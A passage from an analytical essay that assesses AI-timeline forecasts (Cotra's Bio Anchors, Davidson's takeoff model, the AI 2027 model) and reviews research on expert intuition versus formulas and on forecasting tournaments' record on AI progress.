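| Physical computation only | 4.8 | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms only | 5.6 | 16 | 2036 |
| Both | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

The table simplifies Cotra's model. It ignores the limits she put on each trend, and it exaggerates her error on physical computation because she expected spending to grow faster before 2025 than after it. But it supports Alexander's claim that her largest error was on algorithmic progress, the input she had spent least time on. It also shows a large error on physical computation. Alexander thinks she was close on spending and prices but left out a third factor, longer training runs.

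Cotra's mistake about algorithms came partly from data and partly from judgment. Her main source, a comparison of six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019, showed that the computation needed to match the 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. Cotra thought this was probably too fast for transformative AI, because the test was narrow and had a clear score that researchers could work directly on improving. She therefore lengthened the halving time to two or three years. If she had kept the 16 months and changed nothing else, the date in the table would have been about 2044 rather than 2051. Using the right figure would have brought it forward another eight years. Matching the 2012 system turned out to be an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the savings on it, while algorithms for the most advanced AI were improving much faster.

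Cotra let readers change her inputs and see the effect. But her model still gave a probability of less than 10 percent to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, identified one reason in 2022. Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. The table suggests that a range reflecting the real uncertainty about algorithmic progress would alone have spread the possible dates over at least 15 years.

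Even the corrected figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* repeats the estimate that models become three times cheaper to develop each year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that matching an existing system might become 60 times cheaper each year. One critic replied that this result depends on including a few models whose developers had used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms.

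### Davidson's model with new inputs

Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's comparison between the computation AI needs and the computation people can afford, and added a feedback loop in which AI systems attract more investment and speed up research as they take over more tasks, which leads to better AI systems. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports his prediction that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

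John Crox updated the model in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). He replaced Davidson's growth rate for effective compute, about 2.5 times a year, with Epoch AI's figures, which he put at about 12 times. He also lowered the target from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². He reasoned that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate perhaps 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, more than they should have managed if full automation were as far away as Davidson had assumed.

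| Version of the model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original inputs | about 2040 |
| New growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower target only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of 2030 is an average over several scenarios, some of which assume that growth will slow. Epoch AI's numbers alone move the model's date only to late 2034, although Alexander says the model gives 2030 when Crox puts them in. Crox attributes about half the change to those numbers. The other half depends on the 2.5 percent, which he admits is hard to support with evidence. His pessimistic scenario uses 1 percent, slower growth and a longer transition from partial to full automation, and gives 2035 or 2036. His most aggressive scenario had AI automating every task by the end of 2026, which hasn't happened.

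The lower target matters because Cotra had used biology to estimate that quantity. Alexander argues that the choice of anchor made little difference to Bio Anchors, since the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out and the most plausible one gives nearly the same date by itself. That is true of the average, but each tenfold increase in the target still delays the forecast date by two and a half years when effective compute grows 2.5 times a year, and by just under one year when it grows 10.7 times a year. An error in the target therefore shifts the date more in a model that also underestimates growth.

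### Whether the structure was sound

In early 2026, Alexander concluded from Cotra's forecast that a forecaster can do almost everything well and still fail because of one bad estimate. Cotra had assumed that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and that people could measure progress in algorithms as a multiplier on that computation. Both assumptions proved right, though many of her critics had thought them naive. In his view, correcting only her estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to the dates that well-informed people now give.

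Critics replied that the purpose of a forecast is to be right, and that Yudkowsky had come closer with an informal dialogue than Cotra had with a 169-page report. One critic retold the story of the engineer's chalk mark and added that people usually pass on tacit knowledge through apprenticeship, though a dialogue about past mistakes might convey a little of it.

The critics' best evidence is that the same structure easily produced other dates. Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, recalls changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. If careful people can get either 2030 or 2050 from one spreadsheet, its structure does little to determine the date. One critic asked Kokotajlo why he didn't admit that his intuition came first. He answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted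 that people often fit models to what they already believe.

Another critic suspected that social pressure had influenced Cotra's result, and that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander doubts this because she had found only one suitable study of algorithmic progress, which left her little freedom to pick a convenient number. But her 2022 revision, which brought her median forward to about 2040, shows that she had some freedom elsewhere. She changed several parts of the model and said the changes came mostly from further thought and discussion rather than from new events.

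Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, had offered a different defence soon after Yudkowsky published his criticism. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he describes the report as a way to put a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive, because by the time developers can afford to build it by brute force, someone will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. Read this way, the report is consistent with transformative AI arriving in 2030. However, this defence supports the report's method better than its median, because Cotra considered treating her dates as upper limits and decided it was most reasonable to read them as "a rough central estimate".

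Karnofsky's median was about 2060, and he knew people who had read the same report and expected transformative AI within 15 years. This suggests, as Kokotajlo's spreadsheet does, that the model helped people organise their disagreements but did little to resolve them. The link it drew between AI progress and effective compute has held up well, but its use of biology to set the target remains untested, because the people who updated the forecast mostly replaced that part with their own estimates.

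It is also too early to say that Cotra's median was 20 years too late. Her growth rates have proved wrong, but the claim about her median relies on newer forecasts, which could also be wrong.

### Whether Yudkowsky was right for the reasons he gave

Yudkowsky said Cotra's dates for AGI were probably too late, and most forecasters now agree. But only some of the reasons he gave in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* have held up.

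Yudkowsky made a strong objection to Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress. He calculated that if algorithms halve the need for computation every two to three years, they had become only about 50 times more efficient since 2006. Researchers should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021 using the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computing power. Yudkowsky found this absurd, since nobody in 2006 knew how to train neural networks with many layers. He had identified the input that later proved too low, and explained why, without Epoch AI's data. He also suspected that such an adjustable number had helped Cotra arrive at "30 years", which, according to a half-joking rule, is how far away forecasters always place human-level AI.

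Yudkowsky took the argument further than the evidence has so far supported. He expected new approaches to AI to make any such rate irrelevant. He also suspected that if someone scaled up the GPT design to the size Cotra had in mind, its performance would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level expected of a GPT-4. Developers have since gone far beyond that level with neural networks that descend from GPT-3 and still learn by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment he expected something better to replace. Karnofsky, who doubted that a new approach would dominate by 2040, has been closer to the truth on this point.

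Yudkowsky's defenders point to reasoning models, which improve their answers by using more computation when they respond. These sped up progress from 2024 in a way that Cotra's model did not account for. Alexander thinks the change was too small to count as the revolution Yudkowsky described. Both sides can find support in the dialogue. Yudkowsky predicts an "algorithmically different approach" there, but he also says that a modest advance within existing methods would upset Cotra's calculations if it cut costs fast enough. His example was mixture-of-experts, a technique that trains a network in specialised pieces, though he didn't expect it to lead anywhere. Epoch AI lists improvements to that technique among the reasons the Chinese company DeepSeek could train its models so cheaply. The modest version of his prediction has therefore done well.

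Yudkowsky's forecast is harder to score than Cotra's because he mostly declined to give one. He wrote that the right answer about timing was "I don't know". He thought that if AI developers reached AGI by a method as inefficient as gradient descent, they would probably do so before 2040, but he put three question marks after the date. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 article on the dispute, mentions an even-odds bet about 2030 that Yudkowsky made "not totally seriously". Cotra gave a probability for every year, so she ran a greater risk of being visibly wrong.

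He also describes his earlier predictions in the dialogue. In 1999, as a teenager, he wrote that 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human control, and that a nanotechnology war would come before 2015. He says he has learned from those mistakes, and his criticism of Cotra's algorithmic input suggests that he had. But one correct judgment about the direction of an error, from someone who had made bold predictions before, is weak evidence that informal arguments generally work better than models. Someone who believed only that AI would come sooner than most people thought would also have got the direction right.

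### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* tells the story of the next few years month by month. In March 2027, a fictional company develops a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any programming task the company's best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply. The coder then speeds up AI research until superintelligence arrives within the year. To support the story, Lifland and other forecasters published a model of when a superhuman coder would appear.

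The model used two methods. One extended METR's trend in time horizons until AI systems could complete tasks of the length required of a superhuman coder. The other estimated when AI systems would reach the top score on a test of AI research engineering, then added time for each gap between the test and real work, such as handling large codebases. Both simulated research speeding up gradually as AI systems improved, from the speedup they provided at the time to the speedup a superhuman coder would provide.

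The most disputed choice was the shape of the trend. METR's data from 2019 to 2025 fitted a time horizon that doubled every seven months. The modellers gave a large share of the probability to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *k* doublings take

*T* × (1 − 0.9ᵏ) / 0.1

This never exceeds 10*T*, however large *k* becomes. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

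In 2025, titotal published a long critique of the model. One of his main objections was to this curve, which he said had little support in theory or in METR's data and gave a result that hardly depended on how capable AI systems were at the start. To reproduce this effect, the table shows how long it would be before AI systems could do tasks that take a person a working month, if the first doubling takes four and a half months.

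| Time horizon at the start | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| About a thousandth of a second | 29.3 | 132 months | 43 months |

With steady doubling, systems that start out a million times worse arrive seven and a half years later, compared with only 15 months later on the faster curve. Choosing the faster curve therefore mostly determines the forecast, and the measured starting point has little effect. He also found places where the published code didn't match the description of the model.

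The modellers justified the curve by arguing that each doubling may require fewer new skills than the last, since a person who can manage a two-month project can usually manage a four-month one. And if AI systems ever become able to do everything a person can do, however long it takes, their time horizon has to become infinite at some point, which can't happen with steady doubling. These are good reasons to expect the trend to bend upwards eventually, but they don't show that the bend has begun or that each doubling should be 10 percent shorter than the last rather than 3 percent. With 3 percent, the limit in the example would be 150 months instead of 45.

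Another problem is that the modellers did not separately project growth in computation, which METR's trend may depend on. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that exponential growth in computation over the same years probably drove the growth in time horizons, so time horizons would grow more slowly if computation did. A developer can't keep multiplying the cost of its largest training run for long before it runs out of money or electricity. Extending the trend without modelling computation assumes either that its growth will continue or that AI systems will replace that growth by improving algorithms themselves.

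Lifland replied to titotal in detail. He accepted and corrected some of the errors but defended the case for a curve that speeds up. The team then replaced the whole model with the AI Futures Model, which represents computation and research effort explicitly and moved their median for automated coding three to five years later. An outsider could find the faults only because the team had published its code, but the size of the revision also shows how little the first model had constrained the forecast.

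### Where the dates came from, and the record so far

Most of the inputs that determined the dates in *AI 2027* were judgments. The forecasters had to estimate what time horizon a superhuman coder would need, how probable each curve was, how long each gap would take to close and how much AI was already speeding up research. Team members chose different values and got different dates, then adjusted the results for things the model left out. The scenario followed the year its authors considered most likely when they published it, while their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo has said that models help him express, refine and sometimes change his intuitions, which are still central to his forecasts.

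The scenario has been fairly accurate so far. AI progress has run at about 70 to 90 percent of the pace it described, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than it predicted. The scenario places the superhuman coder 23 months after publication. At 90 percent of the predicted pace, it would arrive after about 26 months, in the middle of 2027, and at 70 percent, after about 33 months, in early 2028. The higher revenue doesn't make up for the slower progress, because companies can earn a lot from AI that is useful to customers but can't automate research. The revenue could still speed up progress indirectly if companies spend it on more computation.

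These dates assume that progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, which is doubtful. In the scenario, AI systems speed up their own development, so a small early delay also postpones their later contributions to it. The AI Futures Project's replacement model implied a much longer delay than this arithmetic does.

A good record over the first 20 months is also weak support for the model, because simpler methods would have predicted much the same. If the time horizon starts out doubling every four and a half months, steady growth multiplies it by about 22 in 20 months, and the faster curve multiplies it by about 48. Uncertainty in measuring time horizons, including the choice of tasks, can hide much of that difference. After 36 months, the multiples are 256 and about 40,000. The part of the model that titotal criticised, which also makes the scenario so alarming, therefore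 differs from simpler methods mostly in its predictions for 2027 and 2028.

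## Tacit expertise: when unexplained judgment can be trusted

Most of the inputs that determined the dates in *AI 2027* were judgment calls, and some of Cotra's critics valued tacit knowledge more than her whole spreadsheet. Psychologists have studied how to tell skilled judgment from a confident guess in fields where people find out whether they were right. They have also tested how often a simple formula outperforms experts.

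### Two conditions for skilled intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) approached the question of when to trust intuition from opposite sides. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually think of a single plan, imagine carrying it out, and go ahead if it seems to work. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, starting with his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure of them.

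They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

1. The environment is regular enough to offer valid cues, which are signs that reliably go with what happens next.
2. The expert has had prolonged practice in that environment, with quick and clear feedback.

Both conditions follow from the idea that intuition is a form of recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory, often without her noticing the cue. She can learn to recognise a pattern only if it exists and she has had a chance to observe it. Chess masters recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn.

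Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. By asking them about particular cases, researchers got much of this tacit knowledge into words and identified the signs the nurses had noticed. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital, then wrote a training programme for new staff.

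Stock pickers fail the first condition. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. A trader with 20 years' experience has had plenty of feedback but could learn very little from it. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same group and call the task "simply impossible". That claim is too strong for forecasts a few years ahead, since statistical models comfortably beat the experts in Tetlock's study.

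Feedback can also mislead. Early in the twentieth century, one physician often sensed that particular patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself, and each new case made his intuition seem better.

Real skill tends to be narrow. Auditors can be expert at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Experts often can't tell where their skill ends, because skilled and unskilled intuitions come to mind in the same way. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so Kahneman and Klein recommend judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

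### Formulas against experts

An expert can meet both conditions and still do worse than a formula. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining information about a case. In clinical prediction, a person thinks the case over informally, perhaps with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, someone applies a fixed procedure such as an equation. Paul Meehl had compared the two in a 1954 book covering about 20 studies, mostly of clinical psychologists. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

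*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour, on topics from throat infections to job turnover. Mechanical prediction did better in 63 studies and clinical prediction in 8, with no real difference in the other 65, about half the total. On average, the mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found a modest advantage for statistical methods.

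Even a crude formula can predict better than experts. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) looked at how well University of Oregon professors predicted which psychology graduate students would succeed. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave the students. Dawes then put each applicant's test score, college grades and college's selectivity on a common scale and added them up. This sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the teachers' ratings, although he could compare the committee's ratings for only 23 of the 111 students.

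The table gives correlations with the real outcome for this study and three others, so higher numbers are better.

| Prediction | Human judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients are neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students there | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
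| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Researchers chose the fitted weights to match known outcomes, then tested them on other cases. They built the "model of the judge" by finding the weights that best reproduced the judge's own predictions, without using any outcomes. This model still predicted the outcomes better than the judge did. Dawes and a colleague also generated 10,000 formulas with random weights for each study, fixing only the direction of each variable so that better grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour.

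Consistency explains much of this. If a judge follows some policy and departs from it at random, then, with each term measured as a correlation,

judge's accuracy = accuracy of her policy × her consistency in following it

Suppose an admissions officer's policy correlates at 0.50 with students' later grades, and her ratings correlate at 0.66 with her policy. Her ratings then correlate at only 0.33 with the grades, which would match the judges' result in the second row. If her policy is written down as a formula, the formula's ratings correlate at 0.50 with the grades.

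The exact weights matter less than one might expect. If two variables are unrelated, a formula that counts the first one double and a formula that counts the second one double still have a correlation of 0.80. Experts contribute mainly by choosing the variables and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity were virtually unrelated to how long the patients survived, but a formula using the features that the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

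### What a formula needs

The successful formulas had support that models of AI catastrophe lack, so their success doesn't show that a risk tree must beat Hinton's gut feeling. Dawes says that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per variable before they do better than equal weights. A formula with six inputs, as many as Carlsmith's tree has, would need 90 to 120 past cases, including some that ended in catastrophe.

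Equal weights avoid that problem, but someone still has to know whether each variable raises or lowers the prediction. People had good reason to expect students with high grades to do well later. For AI, people can disagree even about the direction. A trillion-dollar accident might show that AI systems are out of control, or it might frighten governments into preventing something worse, which is roughly what Soares and Carlsmith argued about.

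Correlations also measure how well a formula ranks cases, which is what an admissions committee needs. Adding up warning signs might correctly rank ten AI systems by danger, but it wouldn't show whether the most dangerous one has a 0.1 percent or a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A p(doom) is a claim about the level of risk, and these studies give little reason to trust a simple formula to estimate that level.

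Combining expert judgments by a consistent rule may still work for AI risk. Dawes describes how researchers did this in 1974, when Denver's police wanted new bullets and civil liberties groups objected. Policymakers agreed that three things mattered: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three, and the researchers weighted the ratings equally because nobody could agree on the weights. They found a bullet that the experts rated better than the existing one on every point, and the city council and the other parties accepted it. The method did not require fitting a formula to past shootings. But the experts' ratings drew on physical facts, such as how far a bullet penetrates, and no comparable facts show how likely an AI system is to take power.

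A forecaster could also build a model of her own judgment. Carlsmith, whose best guess varied with his mood, could estimate the risk in 50 imaginary situations, fit a formula to his answers, and use it to remove some of that variation. Whether the steadier estimate was any closer to the truth would depend on how he weighs the evidence. If his weighting is unrelated to the outcome, his estimates will be too, even if he applies it with perfect consistency.

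### Highway engineers with and without formulas

Researchers usually give a formula the right information and calculate its answers without mistakes, advantages that people lack when they analyse a problem themselves. *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (Hammond, Hamm and colleagues, 1984) therefore compared each person's intuition with the same person's analysis. The participants were 21 highway engineers, who each spent about 20 hours on the project.

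The engineers judged 40 stretches of rural road in Colorado for beauty, safety and capacity (the number of vehicles a road can carry in an hour). They worked first from film strips, which encouraged intuition, and later from bar graphs of eight to ten features, such as lane width. Finally, they wrote their own formulas. The researchers expected intuition to do best on beauty and analysis to do best on capacity. The table shows how many engineers did better with the film strips or the bar graphs than with their formulas.

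| Task | Source of the right answer | Did better without the formula | The same, with slips and inconsistency removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Standard engineering manual | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Safety | Accident rate over seven years | 11 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Beauty | Ratings by 91 citizens | 3 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

The result for capacity is surprising because the right answer came from a formula that engineers use to design roads. Hammond and colleagues conclude that analysis is not always superior in practice. That is fair, but the counts make intuition look better than it was, because an engineer's own formula counted as best only if it was more accurate than both other methods. If all three methods were equally accurate, one of the other two would be more accurate than the formula for about two thirds of the engineers. This happened somewhat less often than that on capacity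 and safety, and much less often on beauty. The engineers also wrote their formulas last, so they may have benefited from practice.

Analysis sometimes failed badly. One engineer meant to give the less important features in his safety formula a weight of 0.08 but wrote 0.8, so they counted the most. His answers had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accident rates. Another put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula, which gave a correlation of −0.57. When the researchers corrected this and a smaller slip, the correlation rose to 0.88, and he went from the worst result to the best. Nine of the engineers made mistakes in their capacity formulas. An AI forecaster can guard against such slips by comparing her model's answer with a holistic estimate and rechecking the arithmetic if the two are far apart.

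The prediction about beauty failed for a reason that fits Dawes's findings. The engineers had never written a formula for beauty and couldn't think of anything better than adding up the features. The citizens' ratings followed a weighted sum almost perfectly. The engineers seem to have used much the same rule when they judged by eye, but less consistently. Once the researchers removed the effect of inconsistency, the formulas lost their clear lead.

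### Does explaining a judgment make it worse?

Benjamin Franklin advised his friend Joseph Priestley to list the reasons for and against a decision in two columns over several days and then weigh them, as the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* recounts. Some experiments suggest that this kind of exercise can do harm. If so, a forecaster who turns her judgment into a model might lose part of what made the judgment good.

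*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports two studies comparing students' judgments with experts'. In the first, 49 college students evaluated strawberry jams. Those who first analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed with the experts less than the other students did. In the second, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course, which resembles decomposition. Both exercises moved students' choices further from expert opinion.

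These studies are weak evidence about forecasting. A student who disagrees with an expert about jam may just have different tastes, whereas forecasts can be scored against what happens. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, used tasks with objective measures of quality. Thinking about reasons made people's judgments worse on an "intuitive" task and better on an "analytic" one. Estimating AI risk involves both kinds of task, because choosing six probabilities is largely intuitive and multiplying them is analytic.

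However, in the experiments in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, people who had to justify how they reached their judgments were as accurate as before, though less confident. The wider evidence has also been questioned. Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious* reports that the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argue in a 2023 book that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions fails to replicate. This is a reason not to rely heavily on the jam study, which had 49 students, though it doesn't refute that study's findings.

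A forecaster can avoid most of the danger by writing down a holistic estimate first, a precaution that also helps with lists of scenarios.

### Three kinds of judgment about AI

Some of AI researchers' judgments meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions and others don't, so whether their intuition can be trusted depends on the judgment.

AI researchers get their fastest feedback on whether a training method will work. A researcher with an idea for improving a small model can often train it and see the result within days. If she tests two ideas a week, she will have seen about 1,000 results after ten years. When she doubts a proposal but can't explain why, her colleagues have good reason to listen. Her record may still make her judgment look better than it is, because she probably spends more effort and computing power on the ideas she likes. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects certain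 customers to tip badly, serves them less attentively and gets small tips. She may also learn patterns from small models that don't hold in much larger ones.

Feedback on how soon a capability will arrive comes much more slowly. A forecaster who makes ten predictions a year, each about something two years away, will have seen only about 80 outcomes after ten years. One unexpectedly fast year can make most of her predictions wrong in the same direction, so she learns less from them than she would from 80 independent outcomes. The field also changes while she learns. She could still develop some skill, but neither experience alone nor a job at an AI company shows that she has. She needs a record of scored forecasts to show it. Timeline models need such a record too, and correcting them is also slow. It took several years of data to show that the rate of algorithmic progress Cotra assumed was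 too low.

People who predict whether a future AI system will cause a catastrophe get no feedback on their predictions. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters facing a fire in a skyscraper whose steel supports have lost their heat shielding. Years of fighting ordinary fires give them no chance to learn how such a building behaves. Hinton's decades of work on neural networks may have given him excellent intuitions about how networks learn, but that work gave him no practice at predicting whether AI systems would take control from people.

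This lack of feedback is no reason to trust a model instead, because the outcomes that would have trained Hinton's intuition would also have tested Carlsmith's premises and corrected his inputs. Without that test, a risk tree is a written version of somebody's untrained judgment. Writing the judgment down may make it more consistent, but it could still be wrong. Someone who dismisses Hinton's number because he has had no feedback should be just as doubtful about the 0.2 percent implied by the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises.

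A model can still help people use what skill they have, because they get more feedback on some of its inputs than on others. Researchers get some feedback on whether powerful systems are becoming feasible and whether current training methods produce the behaviour they want, so their unexplained judgments deserve more weight on those inputs than on the final probability. They may also notice a step that the modeller left out. Kahneman and Klein recommend a "premortem" for this purpose, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each member takes two minutes to write down why. An AI company could do this before it releases a system. The exercise would produce possible causes of failure, but it wouldn't give the team a better basis for estimating how likely each one is.

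## Who forecast AI progress well: insiders, researchers and generalists

Forecasters have had no feedback on their predictions of AI catastrophe, but they have started to get it on their predictions of AI progress. From 2022 onwards, AI researchers, superforecasters, company leaders and members of the public predicted how AI systems would score on particular tests and when they would reach particular milestones. By late 2026, many of the outcomes were known, so we can see which groups came closest. But the groups differ in what they know and want as well as in how they reason.

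### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent. Participants worked alone and then in teams, and could earn money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped other people forecast. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay for it, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. This gave participants a reason to think hard, but it didn't reward them for being right when their peers were wrong.

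By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about AI tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

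| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, especially the superforecasters. The experts gave each of the four outcomes roughly two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes resulted from one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so the evidence that the experts understood AI better is closer to a single ratio of two to four. If the outcomes had been independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence.

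Over all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Expecting fast progress helped the experts on AI but hurt them on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The two fields have different experts, but these results are consistent with specialists tending to expect their own technology to advance quickly whether or not it does.

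Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public. Individually, however, they beat neither of two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suits such rules. But simple extrapolation had also beaten the experts in Tetlock's earlier study.

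### A monthly panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will survey the same people every month for at least three years. The panel has 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Each question has written rules for deciding the answer. Participants are paid partly for accuracy, under scoring rules that, like Brier's, reward them for stating what they believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

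For quantities, panellists give low, median and high figures, so the researchers can separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. Each accounts for about half of the variation, which the panel's median forecasts don't show. For example, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems chosen in 2000) by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81 percent and another quarter gave less than 30 percent.

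Early results again exceeded the forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14 percent in 2026 on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, while the four previous best systems had each solved one. Each problem on a test that small is worth nearly seven points, so the forecast was too low, but the size of the gap is partly due to luck.

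Careful question design doesn't prevent every misunderstanding. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of panellists would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert who expected that share to be 23 percent would answer 23 whether they were almost certain or only leaning that way, so the answer doesn't show how likely they thought the scenario was. Readers noticed the mistake, and the institute corrected its paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

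### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Todd writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, so he also scored himself. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

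| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
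| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a leading open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Solution announced in September 2026 |

The last row shows the largest miss. The 2054 date is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, about 28 years ahead of the median forecast. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given a 7 percent chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

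Todd's comparison is least exact about company leaders. He says people would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. The upper end is three times as long as promised, and at that rate a three-year prediction would take nine years. The leaders also rarely gave probabilities, and they disagreed with one another, so how wrong they were depends on which of them one counts. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in perhaps five to ten years.

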